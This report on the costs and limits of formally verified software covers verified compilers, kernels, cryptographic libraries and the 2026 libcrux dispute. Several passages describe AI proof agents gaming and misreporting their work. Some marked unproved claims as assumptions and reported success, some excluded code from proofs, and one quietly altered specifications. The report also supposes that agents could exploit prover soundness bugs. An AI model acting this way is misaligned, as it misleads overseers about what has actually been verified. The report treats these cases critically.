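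The proof in that comparison was also limited. It showed that FrodoKEM never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data, but not that it computes the right answer. Most proofs in the collection have the same limit. Philipp's agents proved functional correctness only for simpler components, such as the hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519 key exchange.

Several faults got past the prover:

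- FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. The program never crashed, so the proof succeeded. Published test examples for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.
- The secure login protocol SSH derives its keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange still worked, because it doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted message then failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a standard implementation. No specification had mentioned the order.
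- The proofs did not cover timing. Philipp used separate tools to look for leaks, which can find some but can't rule them out.

The agents also cheated. When one could not prove certain claims about another encryption method, ML-KEM, it marked them as assumptions, which the prover accepts without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents began to exclude pieces of code from the proof. He could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that communicates over the network, has to stay outside the proof.

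### The going rate in late 2026

Other projects have published costs, but each counts something different. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is an experience report on translating Rust code into Lean, the approach Microsoft uses for SymCrypt. Agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean. The cost averaged "a few dollars per line of Rust code" but varied widely between algorithms and models. That is roughly a hundredth of seL4's $350 per line. But the new figure appears to cover only model usage, and cryptographic code is easier to verify than a kernel.

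Time savings are just as hard to compare. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent spent 11.4 hours on proofs for a library whose developers had reported five months of effort. The paper warns against calculating a speedup from these figures, because the five months are calendar time rather than hours worked, and the agent started only after people had written the main specifications, chosen the order of the proofs and set up the tools.

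Using a cheaper reasoning setting can raise the cost of each completed repository. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents could write and prove entire software repositories. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting cost $2,865 in total and completed 27 repositories, or $106 each. At its medium setting it cost $928 but completed only two, or $464 each. The medium setting cost less per specification, at 53 cents against $1.21, because it completed the easy ones. The cost per completed repository is more informative, because a repository with one unproved part is not verified.

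### Costs that remain

Someone still has to decide what the program should do. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried writing only the specifications and leaving all the code and proofs to an agent. His program was a small SAT solver, which looks for a way to make a logical formula true. That goal is easy to state, but the program's main invariant took about 50 lines. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, got the invariant wrong at first, so the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed. He found the method much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but probably slower than just writing the program. He guesses that generating the proofs cost about 100 times as much as generating the code.

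Agents can write specifications too. *SpecAgent* (2026) produces them for C programs at about 62 cents each, whereas specifying and proving one parser for website certificates by hand took five months. The tool is useful for the many small conditions that a prover needs inside a program. But it can't determine what the program is for, and a specification drawn from faulty code may just describe the faulty behavior.

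People therefore still have to check the specification, and AI has made this harder in one respect. Spiwack's agent sometimes altered his specifications or assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and such changes are easy to miss among thousands of lines of new proof. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where any change is easy to see. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI has changed the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

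The xv6 figures fit this view. Nobody has to read the 1.27 million lines of proof, because Rocq checks them. But the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about as many as seL4's specification has, and an error there could make the theorem meaningless. These lines include the researchers' models of the memory and devices, which had to match real hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and two physical or simulated processors, and found 35 differences from their models. One serious difference was that their model of the disk always carried out requests in order, whereas the emulated disk could reorder them. Correcting the model meant revising an invariant and the proofs that used it.

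The last task is to state what a proof covers, which takes little money but some discipline. Potts and colleagues recommended in 2014 that anyone who claims a system is verified should state precisely what has been proved and under which assumptions. Philipp's paper includes a table that lists, for each module, what the prover established, what other tools checked and what he only tested. Without the table, a reader could easily think the 49,280 proved claims show that FrodoKEM encrypts correctly.

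## Which bugs did the proofs miss?

seL4, CompCert and HACL* have all had bugs. On the published record, none of these was a case of proved code violating its specification. The faults were in unproved code, in specifications or in tools. Much of that record comes from the people who built the software, so it matters who looked for bugs and how hard.

### Six CPU-years of random programs

The strongest evidence for formal verification comes from outsiders who tried to find bugs in a verified compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to test 11 compilers, including CompCert, the verified one.

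Csmith generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. This test works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith's programs avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and their results don't depend on any of the 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

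One GCC bug, for example, affected a comparison between a signed 8-bit variable holding 1 and an unsigned 8-bit variable holding 255. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux produced code that reported 1 as the larger.

Over three years the group reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They found both kinds of error in the commercial compilers within a few hours.

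Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, where most of the optimisations are. It found errors there in every compiler tested except CompCert, whose middle is proved correct. CompCert did have bugs in its unproved parts. But by early 2011, after the equivalent of about six years of testing on one processor, Csmith could not get the development version to produce wrong code.

Csmith and CompCert are public, so anyone can repeat the test. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0. He ran another million through version 2.1 with a new optimisation that copies a function's code into the places that call it. He found no wrong code in either run. Leroy replied that Csmith had also found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error, which CompCert's theorem permits.

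An error-free run of a million programs is weaker evidence than it sounds. In an earlier experiment of that size, Yang and colleagues found 54 wrong-code errors per million programs for GCC 4.5.0 and 2 for LLVM 2.8. A compiler with LLVM's error rate would compile a million programs without an error about one time in seven. But LLVM reached that rate after its developers had fixed many bugs that Csmith found, whereas the proved part of CompCert had needed no such repairs.

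The 2011 version of Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so it did not test how CompCert handles them. Comparing compilers also can't reveal an error that all of them share. Yang and colleagues thought such an error unlikely because they never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

### seL4's own record

The main claim about seL4 comes from the project's own page on its proofs, which reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. That record covers about 10,000 lines of code and more than 15 years of testing and use. The project also reports no integrity violation in verified code since it finished proving integrity.

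Outsiders can check this, because the code and proofs have been open source since July 2014. They would refute the claim by finding a single system call that puts the kernel into a state the abstract specification forbids, on hardware that behaves as the model assumes. They could search for such a call by copying Csmith's method, running random sequences of system calls on both the kernel and the executable specification and comparing the results.

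The unverified configurations offer a rough comparison, since the same developers wrote them and they share much of the code. They have had serious bugs:

- In its notes for version 13.0.0, seL4 (2024) lists a crash that affected Arm systems with several cores and virtual machines.
- In its notes for version 14.0.0, seL4 (2025) lists a crash in the support for virtual machines on Intel processors. It had been there since version 4.0.0, and an engineer at another company, Neutrality, found and fixed it.
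- The July 2026 release fixed a worse fault in the same Intel support. A malicious virtual machine, working with the program that managed it, could run its own code inside the kernel.

This evidence is confounded because virtual machines and multiple cores are also among the hardest features to get right. Better evidence comes from bugs that people found while writing proofs. Ryan Barry was proving integrity for the 64-bit Arm version when he discovered that the kernel could undo a change to a virtual machine's timer. Alison Felizzi found the same bug independently. Work on the real-time version's proofs exposed several more bugs, which the July 2026 release fixed.

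A verified kernel can still have defects even if its verified code has none. The table sorts the known faults by where they originated.

| Origin of the fault | CompCert | seL4 | HACL* and its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved code that violates its specification | None known | None known | None known |
| Unproved code | Type conversions, printing of instructions, memory copies | Boot code, cache maintenance, switching between threads | Hand-written C for particular platforms |
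| Specification or model | Details of processor instructions | Assumptions about hardware | Two specifications |
| Tools | None known to have caused wrong code | An error in GCC | Six bugs in KaRaMeL, 26 in F* |

### Bugs in unproved code

The first wrong-code error that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert involved this C expression, in which x is an unsigned integer:

-1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is 1 if x is not zero, and 0 otherwise. Since −1 is smaller than both, the comparison is always true and should give 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that gave 0. It had compared the values as unsigned numbers, so the 32 bits that represent −1 were read as 4,294,967,295.

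This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, which prepares the source program for the proved passes. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to include C's automatic conversions between integer types.

Monniaux and Boulmé, who work on a version of CompCert with extra features, describe later bugs at the other end of the compiler, where unproved code expands and prints the assembly instructions. In their own version, this code printed a "not both" instruction as "both". In the official version, it printed the arguments in the wrong order for some instructions that multiply two numbers and add a third. These instructions are rare, so the errors lasted a long time. A more serious bug affected copies of memory blocks on four types of processor. CompCert incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, and as a result emitted incorrect code without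 warning.

The seL4 cache-maintenance bug fixed in July 2026 had been present in every earlier version. On 32-bit Arm, a program could make a page of memory accessible and then remove the page table that recorded the page's location. This left the program with an outdated capability for the page. If the program used that capability to request cache maintenance, the kernel tried to reach memory that was no longer accessible, and the whole system crashed. The seL4 Foundation rated the bug critical, though components in systems built with its two standard frameworks don't have the capabilities needed to trigger it.

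The same release fixed a leak between virtual machines on Arm. When the kernel switched threads, it failed to save and restore one register. One thread could therefore change a value that another had written there and not yet read back. Both bugs could occur in verified configurations, because they were in code that the proofs assume is correct.

A third example shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on its model of the hardware. The seL4 kernel zeroes memory before reusing it, but on some Arm chips the zeros did not reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 project acknowledged in its 2024 release notes that this "breaks functional correctness" in a sense. The bug does not contradict the project's claim about verified code, because the proof does not cover the cache, but that distinction would matter less to a user who relied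 on the kernel to clear memory.

HACL* has a similar weak spot. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of the library, which Bhargavan helped to create. Its most common bugs were in the hand-written C that connects the generated code to particular platforms. This C is only about 1,800 lines, or 1.3% of the code, but users kept finding errors in it on systems that the developers had not tested. Some errors involved byte order. One processor may store the 32-bit number 1 as the bytes 1, 0, 0, 0 and another as 0, 0, 0, 1, so code written for the first reads the wrong number on the second. Bhargavan does not give the total number of bugs.

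### Wrong specifications

The HACL* developers twice found a mistake in a specification they had used for their proofs. They had to correct the specification, then the code, then the proofs. Bhargavan does not identify the algorithms or explain how the developers found the mistakes.

Two specification bugs in nine years is low for a library that covers most modern cryptographic algorithms. Official standards give cryptography an advantage here. A kernel or a compiler also depends on a description of the processor, and CompCert's descriptions contained several errors.

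One bug involved the distance between two memory locations. A PowerPC instruction can specify a distance of at most about 32,000 bytes because it has only 16 bits for the number, but CompCert's model did not include this limit. When a function needed a very large block of memory, CompCert could produce an instruction with a distance of 44,432 bytes. The theorem still held because the model allowed that instruction, but the assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected it. Monniaux and Boulmé report a similar, later problem on 64-bit Arm and warn that another wrong size might get past the assembler.

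Other errors were harmless when found but could have caused trouble later. Some of CompCert's assembly operations use extra registers for intermediate results. The model has to list these registers so that the compiler doesn't leave anything important in them. The lists were incomplete on three types of processor, but this did no harm because CompCert never kept lasting data in the unlisted registers.

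But suppose a developer had added a standard optimisation, in which a function that calls no others keeps its return address in a register instead of saving it to memory. One of the faulty operations could then have overwritten the address, making the function return to the wrong place. The developer could still have proved the optimisation correct in Rocq, without any proof failing.

Monniaux and Boulmé's own version had an error of this kind for the KVX, a processor that can load data before the program has checked whether the address is valid. If the address is invalid, the processor returns 0 instead of stopping the program. In the model, every such load from outside the blocks that the program had reserved returned 0. The real processor manages memory in larger pages, so an address just past the end of a block is often valid, and loading from it can return any number. An optimisation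 that relied on getting 0 would have been provably correct in the model but wrong on the chip. The developers changed the model so that the result of such a load is undefined.

### An 8-bit sum with two answers

KaRaMeL, the unproved program that translates HACL* into C, has had six bugs that its safeguards missed. Ahman and colleagues illustrate one by computing (255 + 1) / 2 with 8-bit numbers, which can be at most 255.

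| Step | Low*, the source language | C |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding | Keeps the numbers at 8 bits | Converts them to a wider type, usually 32 bits |
| 255 + 1 | 0, because the sum wraps around | 256 |
| Divide by 2 | 0 | 128 |

KaRaMeL had translated each operation into the C operation that looked the same. The proof was about a program that returns 0, but the compiled program returned 128. This was a bug, even though 128 is the mathematically correct answer and the midpoint a binary search between 1 and 255 would need, because everything proved about the rest of the program assumed a 0 at this point.

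The difference often doesn't affect the result. If the program stores the sum in an 8-bit variable before using it, C cuts 256 down to 0, which matches Low*. The results also match if the program next multiplies the sum and keeps only the lowest 8 bits. But the extra bit changes the result of a division, and it can change the result of a comparison. KaRaMeL now adjusts the C code to give the same answer as Low*.

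C's automatic conversions between integer types also led to bugs in CompCert's front end and in the version of GCC that treated 1 as greater than 255. Many people get the conversion rules wrong, so a proof would help, but only if the model includes the rules and the proof covers the code that applies them.

The other five bugs in KaRaMeL were as follows:

- A hand-written function for comparing secrets without leaking them through timing was wrong. The team rewrote it in Low* and proved the new version.
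- Some code created a new variable from an older one with the same name. In the C translation, the new variable referred to itself.
- Hand-written code stored a 32-bit number at an address that might not be a multiple of four, which the C standard does not allow.
- C discarded some temporary arrays sooner than Low* did, so a program could go on using memory that was no longer reserved for it.
- The generated code sometimes added 0 to a null pointer, which is a pointer to nothing. The team learned only years later that this was undefined behaviour in C.

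To fix the last bug properly, the team would have had to change their model of pointers and revise a huge number of proofs. They decided to run extra tests on the C code instead. Shortly before their paper went to press, the C standard committee made the operation legal.

Ahman and colleagues report that the proof on paper, KaRaMeL's internal checks and the C compiler all missed these six bugs. The developers had to trace them from tests that gave wrong results.

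### When the proof checker is wrong

A soundness bug is an error in a verification tool that lets it accept a proof of something false. Ahman and colleagues count 26 in F*, three of them still open in June 2026. Most were ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing check, but three were errors in the logic itself.

One of those three came from combining two reasonable rules. The first is that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. The second is that a function on all integers can also serve as a function on the non-negative ones. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = |x|, the absolute value of x, agree on every non-negative number, so the first rule makes them equal there. If the tool then drops the restriction to non-negative numbers, it can derive f(−1) = g(−1), which means −1 = 1. Someone can use a false equation like this to prove any statement, including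 that a faulty program is correct.

Other tools have had soundness bugs too, including Lean, Rocq and Dafny, another language for writing proved programs. Ahman and colleagues think these bugs have little practical effect, because triggering one usually takes a strange program that ordinary users rarely write. The HACL* developers also regularly recheck their proofs with the latest version of F*, so a proof that depended on a bug that has since been fixed should now fail.

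This reassurance applies mainly to people who want a true proof. An AI agent trying to satisfy the checker might search for the strange programs that people avoid. Philipp's agents already marked claims as assumptions when they could not prove them. A proof that relied on a soundness bug would be harder for a reviewer to spot, because it would contain no such mark.

### The same pattern in distributed systems

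In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in a different kind of verified software. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol that lets them agree even when machines crash or messages get lost. The group read the code of three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, wrote tests for them, and deliberately disrupted the network and the disk.

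They found 16 bugs.

| Origin | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, so a partial request crashed the server |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

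None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the group searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. IronFleet had the least unproved code and none of the 11 bugs in the first row.

One of those 11 comes close to being a bug in proved code. Verdi's developers had used Rocq to prove correct a function that lists the entries a computer missed while offline. The function calls itself once for each entry, and every unfinished call uses memory. When a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the server that tried to help it ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. The lagging computer could then crash the other servers one after another. The proof showed that the function returns the right list, but it treated the function as a mathematical one, which can't run out of memory.

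The specification bug in IronFleet suggests testing a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If the proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap. IronFleet's program did avoid carrying out a request twice, but Fonseca's group disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. They then built a tool that makes random changes of this kind. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap in IronFleet's specification and did not consider it a bug. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

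The error in the build tool was more alarming. The tool ran the prover on each file and read the output, but stopped reading before the line that reported a crash. If the prover crashed, the tool would therefore accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because it mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. A bug in a small program that nobody thought of as part of the proof could have invalidated the whole proof.

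Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary software fail, but proved code fails only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first. Most of the 16 bugs were in places where a single mistake could still cause a failure.

### How much a proof can prevent

The value of a proof depends on how many bugs would otherwise have been in the part it covers. Fonseca's group also sampled a year of bug reports from four unproved distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, only 12 were in the protocols, while 230 were in the storage of data on individual machines and 160 were in management tools. A perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented about 2% of the total, though protocol bugs can be unusually serious, so this count may understate the benefit. The proof of CompCert did more good because it covered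 the part of a compiler where Csmith found many errors in other compilers.

This evidence comes from a few systems. The three systems in Fonseca's study were prototypes with few users. The figures for HACL*, KaRaMeL and F* come from their developers, who know the code best but have a reason to view the proved parts favorably. They also decide which side of the verification boundary a bug falls on. Bug counts leave out bugs that nobody has looked for, and only the Csmith tests and Fonseca's study report how long outsiders searched for bugs in proved code.

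AI systems have begun to add to the outside scrutiny. The seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 after an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover, even in verified configurations. In its announcement, the Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. It mentioned no fault in the proved code, which fits the pattern, but the audit targeted the code outside the proofs.

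## What does the 2026 dispute over the libcrux library show?

Most of the published evidence about HACL*'s bugs comes from the people who built it. In February 2026, however, an outside security auditor, Nadim Kobeissi, began publishing flaws in libcrux, a newer library that reuses HACL* code. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and a companion library called hpke-rs, nine of them in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs.

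The company Cryspen developed libcrux in the Rust language. For older algorithms, its developers translated HACL* code into Rust and added unproved functions for calling it. For newer ones, they write the Rust themselves, and the tool Hax translates it into F* for the proofs. The newer algorithms include ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The messaging service Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM. In June 2026, Cryspen launched CE Labs, a spin-off for cryptographic engineering (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and later sources attribute libcrux to CE Labs.

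Both sides had a commercial interest. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and in May 2026 released a competitor to hpke-rs. Cryspen offers support for libcrux and builds verification tools, so doubts about its proofs could drive customers away. Anyone can check the technical findings against the public code, but the account of how Cryspen treated Kobeissi's reports comes mainly from him.

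### Errors in the unproved code

The first serious fault came to light in November 2025, before Kobeissi's audit, when Filippo Valsorda, another cryptographer, reported that the same starting value gave different keys on two Arm machines. Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on the hash function SHA-3, which libcrux computed with an instruction that some Arm processors lack. On those processors it used an unproved substitute, which passed its arguments incorrectly. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the wrong hashes led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan, then Cryspen's chief research scientist, had written the substitute, but the machines he tested on never ran it.

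A separate error, in byte order, affected Signal's users. Signal regularly replaces the keys that protect a conversation. The code in its *spqr-syft* (2025) does this with a form of ML-KEM that splits the encrypted data into two parts, and it stores its intermediate state as bytes. Libcrux has separate ML-KEM code for different kinds of processor. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which summarizes Kobeissi's paper, these versions handled byte order inconsistently. One version could therefore misread a number that another had stored, and some of HACL*'s hand-written C had a similar error. Signal users on several operating systems had messages that failed to decrypt until a fix arrived. A test that runs only one version would miss such an error, because that version reads bytes in the order it wrote them.

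Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* describes four more flaws, for which Kobeissi submitted fixes in early February. The most serious was in hpke-rs, whose encryption methods need a different number, called a nonce, for every message under the same key. Hpke-rs counted messages with a 32-bit integer, and its overflow check compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit integer can reach. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to 0 without warning and the nonces would repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. As with Bentley's binary search, a proof using 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, but nobody had proved this code correct.

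### Bhargavan's reply

Bhargavan replied publicly on February 12 that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, which the project documents, and that everything else, including the Rust compiler, Hax and F*, needs ordinary review and testing. He said libcrux was still a pre-release library and that people should consult its developers before using it. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unproved code, and added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also said that all the code had to be re-verified before the developers accepted any proposed change.

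His account of where bugs occur fits HACL*'s history. The claim about re-verification was much weaker, and Kobeissi attacked it the same day.

### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To shorten messages, the sender compresses each number to d bits and the receiver expands it again. The official standard defines the expansion of a compressed number y as

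3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Programs usually round by adding half the divisor, then dividing and dropping the remainder. The divisor here is 2ᵈ, so the number to add is 2ᵈ⁻¹. Libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead. That is the right number for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had apparently copied it from there.

| d | y | Standard | Libcrux's specification |
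|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The specification was plainly wrong, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* overstates the error. It says that the two formulas give different results on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. That is true when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but when d is 11 the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

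The running code was right, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But libcrux's build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, while the project's status page listed the module as verified. The constant had been wrong since Bhargavan wrote the first version of the specification in August 2024. That version also left out a mathematical transformation that both the standard and the code apply during encryption. The HACL* developers ran their specifications on published examples, and the same test would very probably have caught both errors.

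### A false statement that the build accepted

One libcrux function unpacks a string of bytes into 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. A lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) stated that every number the function returns fits into a single bit, and so is either 0 or 1. The developer had apparently copied the lemma from the 1-bit version of the function and forgotten to change a 1 to a 12. The proof that the function works correctly relied on this lemma.

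F* should reject the lemma, but it never tried to prove it. Symbolic Software found three reasons:

- The file was on a list of slow modules, whose proofs the build accepted unchecked by default.
- In that mode, the proof script for the lemma approved every goal without examining it.
- No automated build in the repository changed the default.

The status page again listed the file as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* skips the proofs.

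If Kobeissi read the build files correctly, Bhargavan was wrong to say that every change re-verified all the code. That is more serious than a mistyped number, since an unchecked proof gives no more assurance than a code comment. His statement that nobody had found bugs in verified code is harder to judge. It holds in a narrow sense, because the running code was correct in each of these cases, but nobody had fully verified that code, even where the status page listed it as verified.

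### What Cryspen fixed, and what remains in dispute

Cryspen fixed several of the errors in running code. GitLab's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf* (2026) dates the advisory for hpke-rs to February 13, and the advisory text on GCVE credits Kobeissi as the first to report the counter overflow. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) acknowledges that on March 4 the developers merged fixes for two errors he had found in ML-DSA's signature check. One test used a limit about twice as high as it should have been and could never reject anything. The other checked the previous row's count instead of the current row's, so a bad count in the last row got through.

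The two sides often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. Kobeissi argued that the row error could help an attacker forge signatures. RustSec's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026) rates it 8.7 out of 10, but only for the risk of a crash. Kobeissi also found that generating Ed25519 signature keys wasted 5 of 256 random bits. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0026* (2026) gives that flaw a severity of 0.0, and he agreed that 251 bits are enough. The total of thirteen flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much danger users were in.

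They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) accuses Cryspen of closing Kobeissi's proposed fixes, blocking his account and then using the fixes without credit. The advisories do credit him for reporting the problems. Cryspen's *Security Policy* asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that Cryspen will close public reports.

One of Kobeissi's technical conclusions goes too far. He found that a specification of multiplication computed x × x instead of x × y, and he concluded that all proofs about ML-DSA's code for AVX2, a set of fast Intel instructions, rest on false foundations. But F* hid the faulty definition from the solver and gave it only separate assumptions, which describe ordinary multiplication. The definition and the assumptions contradict each other, so a proof that used both could establish anything, but a proof that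 used only the assumptions would still be about ordinary multiplication. The better objection is that nobody had proved those assumptions.

A flaw reported in May 2026 could matter more. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) describes an error in a different AVX2 function. An attacker who had created the verification key could get an invalid signature accepted. If a fully checked proof covered that function, Bhargavan's February statement no longer holds even in the narrow sense.

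Some of the unproved code had evidently received little of the ordinary testing that Bhargavan recommended. Symbolic Software found a function in Cryspen's TLS software that rejected about 75% of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the standard encoding adds an extra byte to a number whose first bit is 1. The function rejected any number with the extra byte. Each number has a one-in-two chance of needing that byte, so only ½ × ½ = ¼ of valid signatures passed. Testing the function on ten random valid signatures would have had a more than 99.9999% chance of revealing the error.

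### Is the proof about the program that runs?

In April, Kobeissi examined Hax in *Verification Facade* (2026). Hax translates Rust into F* in 35 unproved stages, and an error in any of them could produce a proof about a different program from the one that runs, as happened with KaRaMeL's 8-bit sum. Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate several kinds of gap.

The clearest example involves the encryption algorithm ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a word by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The library that Hax uses in F* declares rotation without defining what it computes, so F* would accept the same proofs about a program that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would make the cipher weaker. Standard test examples would catch that mistake. Another program uses a command that inserts an unproved claim into the proof, much as Philipp's agents did. A third exploits integer overflow,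 which stops the program in the F* model, whereas in a finished Rust program the number normally wraps around. The overflow causes harm only if a caller violates the function's precondition, and a proof about the caller would rule that out.

Kobeissi built these five programs himself, so they are not faults in libcrux. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that only three passed F*'s full check, and attributes the other two programs' failures to an unrelated limitation of F*. It also accepts that Hax gives real assurance for arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of repetitions.

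### Amazon has the same problems

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five kinds, which Red Sky Alliance summarises. The table pairs each with a flaw that fits it.

| Where the failure occurs | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions specific to one type of processor | The faulty SHA-3 substitute |
| Code that calls proved functions | Hpke-rs failed to reject an all-zero shared secret, as its standard requires |
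| A specification that omits a practical requirement | Libcrux accepted two forms of a signature where Bitcoin allows only one |
| Code that joins proved parts together | The ML-DSA test that checked the wrong row |
| The specification or proof itself | The constant 1,664 |

Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but Amazon manages them differently. It states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs them automatically on every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified on which processors.

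Amazon's proofs can be narrower than those for HACL*. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* describes proofs that apply only to inputs of certain fixed lengths, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. The paper states this limit, so users know to test other lengths. The developers of mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library that Amazon uses, publish a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs and ask readers to report any risks missing from it.

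Comparisons between independent libraries support Kobeissi's own finding that the errors in libcrux's ML-KEM specification had not reached its running code. bshastry (2026), in *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, ran about 181 million calls to test mlkem-native against other libraries and found no disagreement. Given the same random input, libcrux, mlkem-native and a third library also produced identical output.

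### Keeping a claim of proof honest

Bhargavan and Kobeissi largely agree that developers should re-run every proof after every change, list their unproven assumptions, and state publicly which code the proofs cover. They disagree about whether Cryspen had done so.

An outsider can check much of this with a text search. Kobeissi's audit method starts by finding the annotations and build settings that exempt code from proof. The auditor then compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the solver receives the claims, and compares the developers' public statements with the build settings. Kobeissi also recommends that automated builds run every proof on every change, flagging slow proofs instead of skipping them. He recommends that proof scripts fail when checking is off, too. Either change would have drawn attention to the false 12-bit lemma.

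Cryspen has changed some of its practices. Before the dispute, its *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) described ML-KEM's serialization and high-level code as formally verified, though Kobeissi found unchecked proofs in these areas. Cryspen's *libcrux library* now claims verification only for "large sections" of the code. Since February 2026, Cryspen's policy has been to issue a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Before that, according to Symbolic Software, an outsider had to file the only advisory about the SHA-3 fault. Advisories matter especially for verified software because users who trust the label may see little reason to update.

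AI-written proofs need the same discipline, since nobody will read most of them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a system that uses mechanical checks, rather than instructions to the model, to stop the model from reporting false success. The paper also states that its proofs for one library cover the portable code but not the versions that use special processor instructions.

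*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to Signal's own library. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the library's machine code, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's core checks it against an approved specification. Starting from machine code avoids a translation like the one Hax performs. People must still trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, where a wrong constant could do as much damage as the one in libcrux's specification.

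## How much of the code that trains a network can be proved correct?

Researchers have proved that small training systems compute gradients correctly. Automatic tools can also check a plan for splitting the training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights across thousands of chips. These results do not yet amount to a proof of a whole training pipeline, and most of them ignore the rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

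Training repeats one cycle. The program takes a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes a loss, a number that is lower when the outputs are better. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the weights to raise a reward instead. The table gives a possible specification for each part of the code.

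| Part of the pipeline | What a specification could require |
|---|---|
| Loss or reward code | The number measures what the developers wrote down, for example 0 exactly when the output obeys a rule |
| Gradient computation | The result is the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, at least on average |
| Optimiser | The new weights follow the published update formula |
| Splitting the work across chips | The chips together compute what one huge machine would |
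| Tensor compiler, which rewrites operations on arrays of numbers | The faster program gives the same result for arrays of every size |
| Kernels, the small programs that run on each chip | Each performs its operation within a stated rounding error and changes no other memory |
| Data handling | Every example in a batch reaches the right chip once, with its own label |

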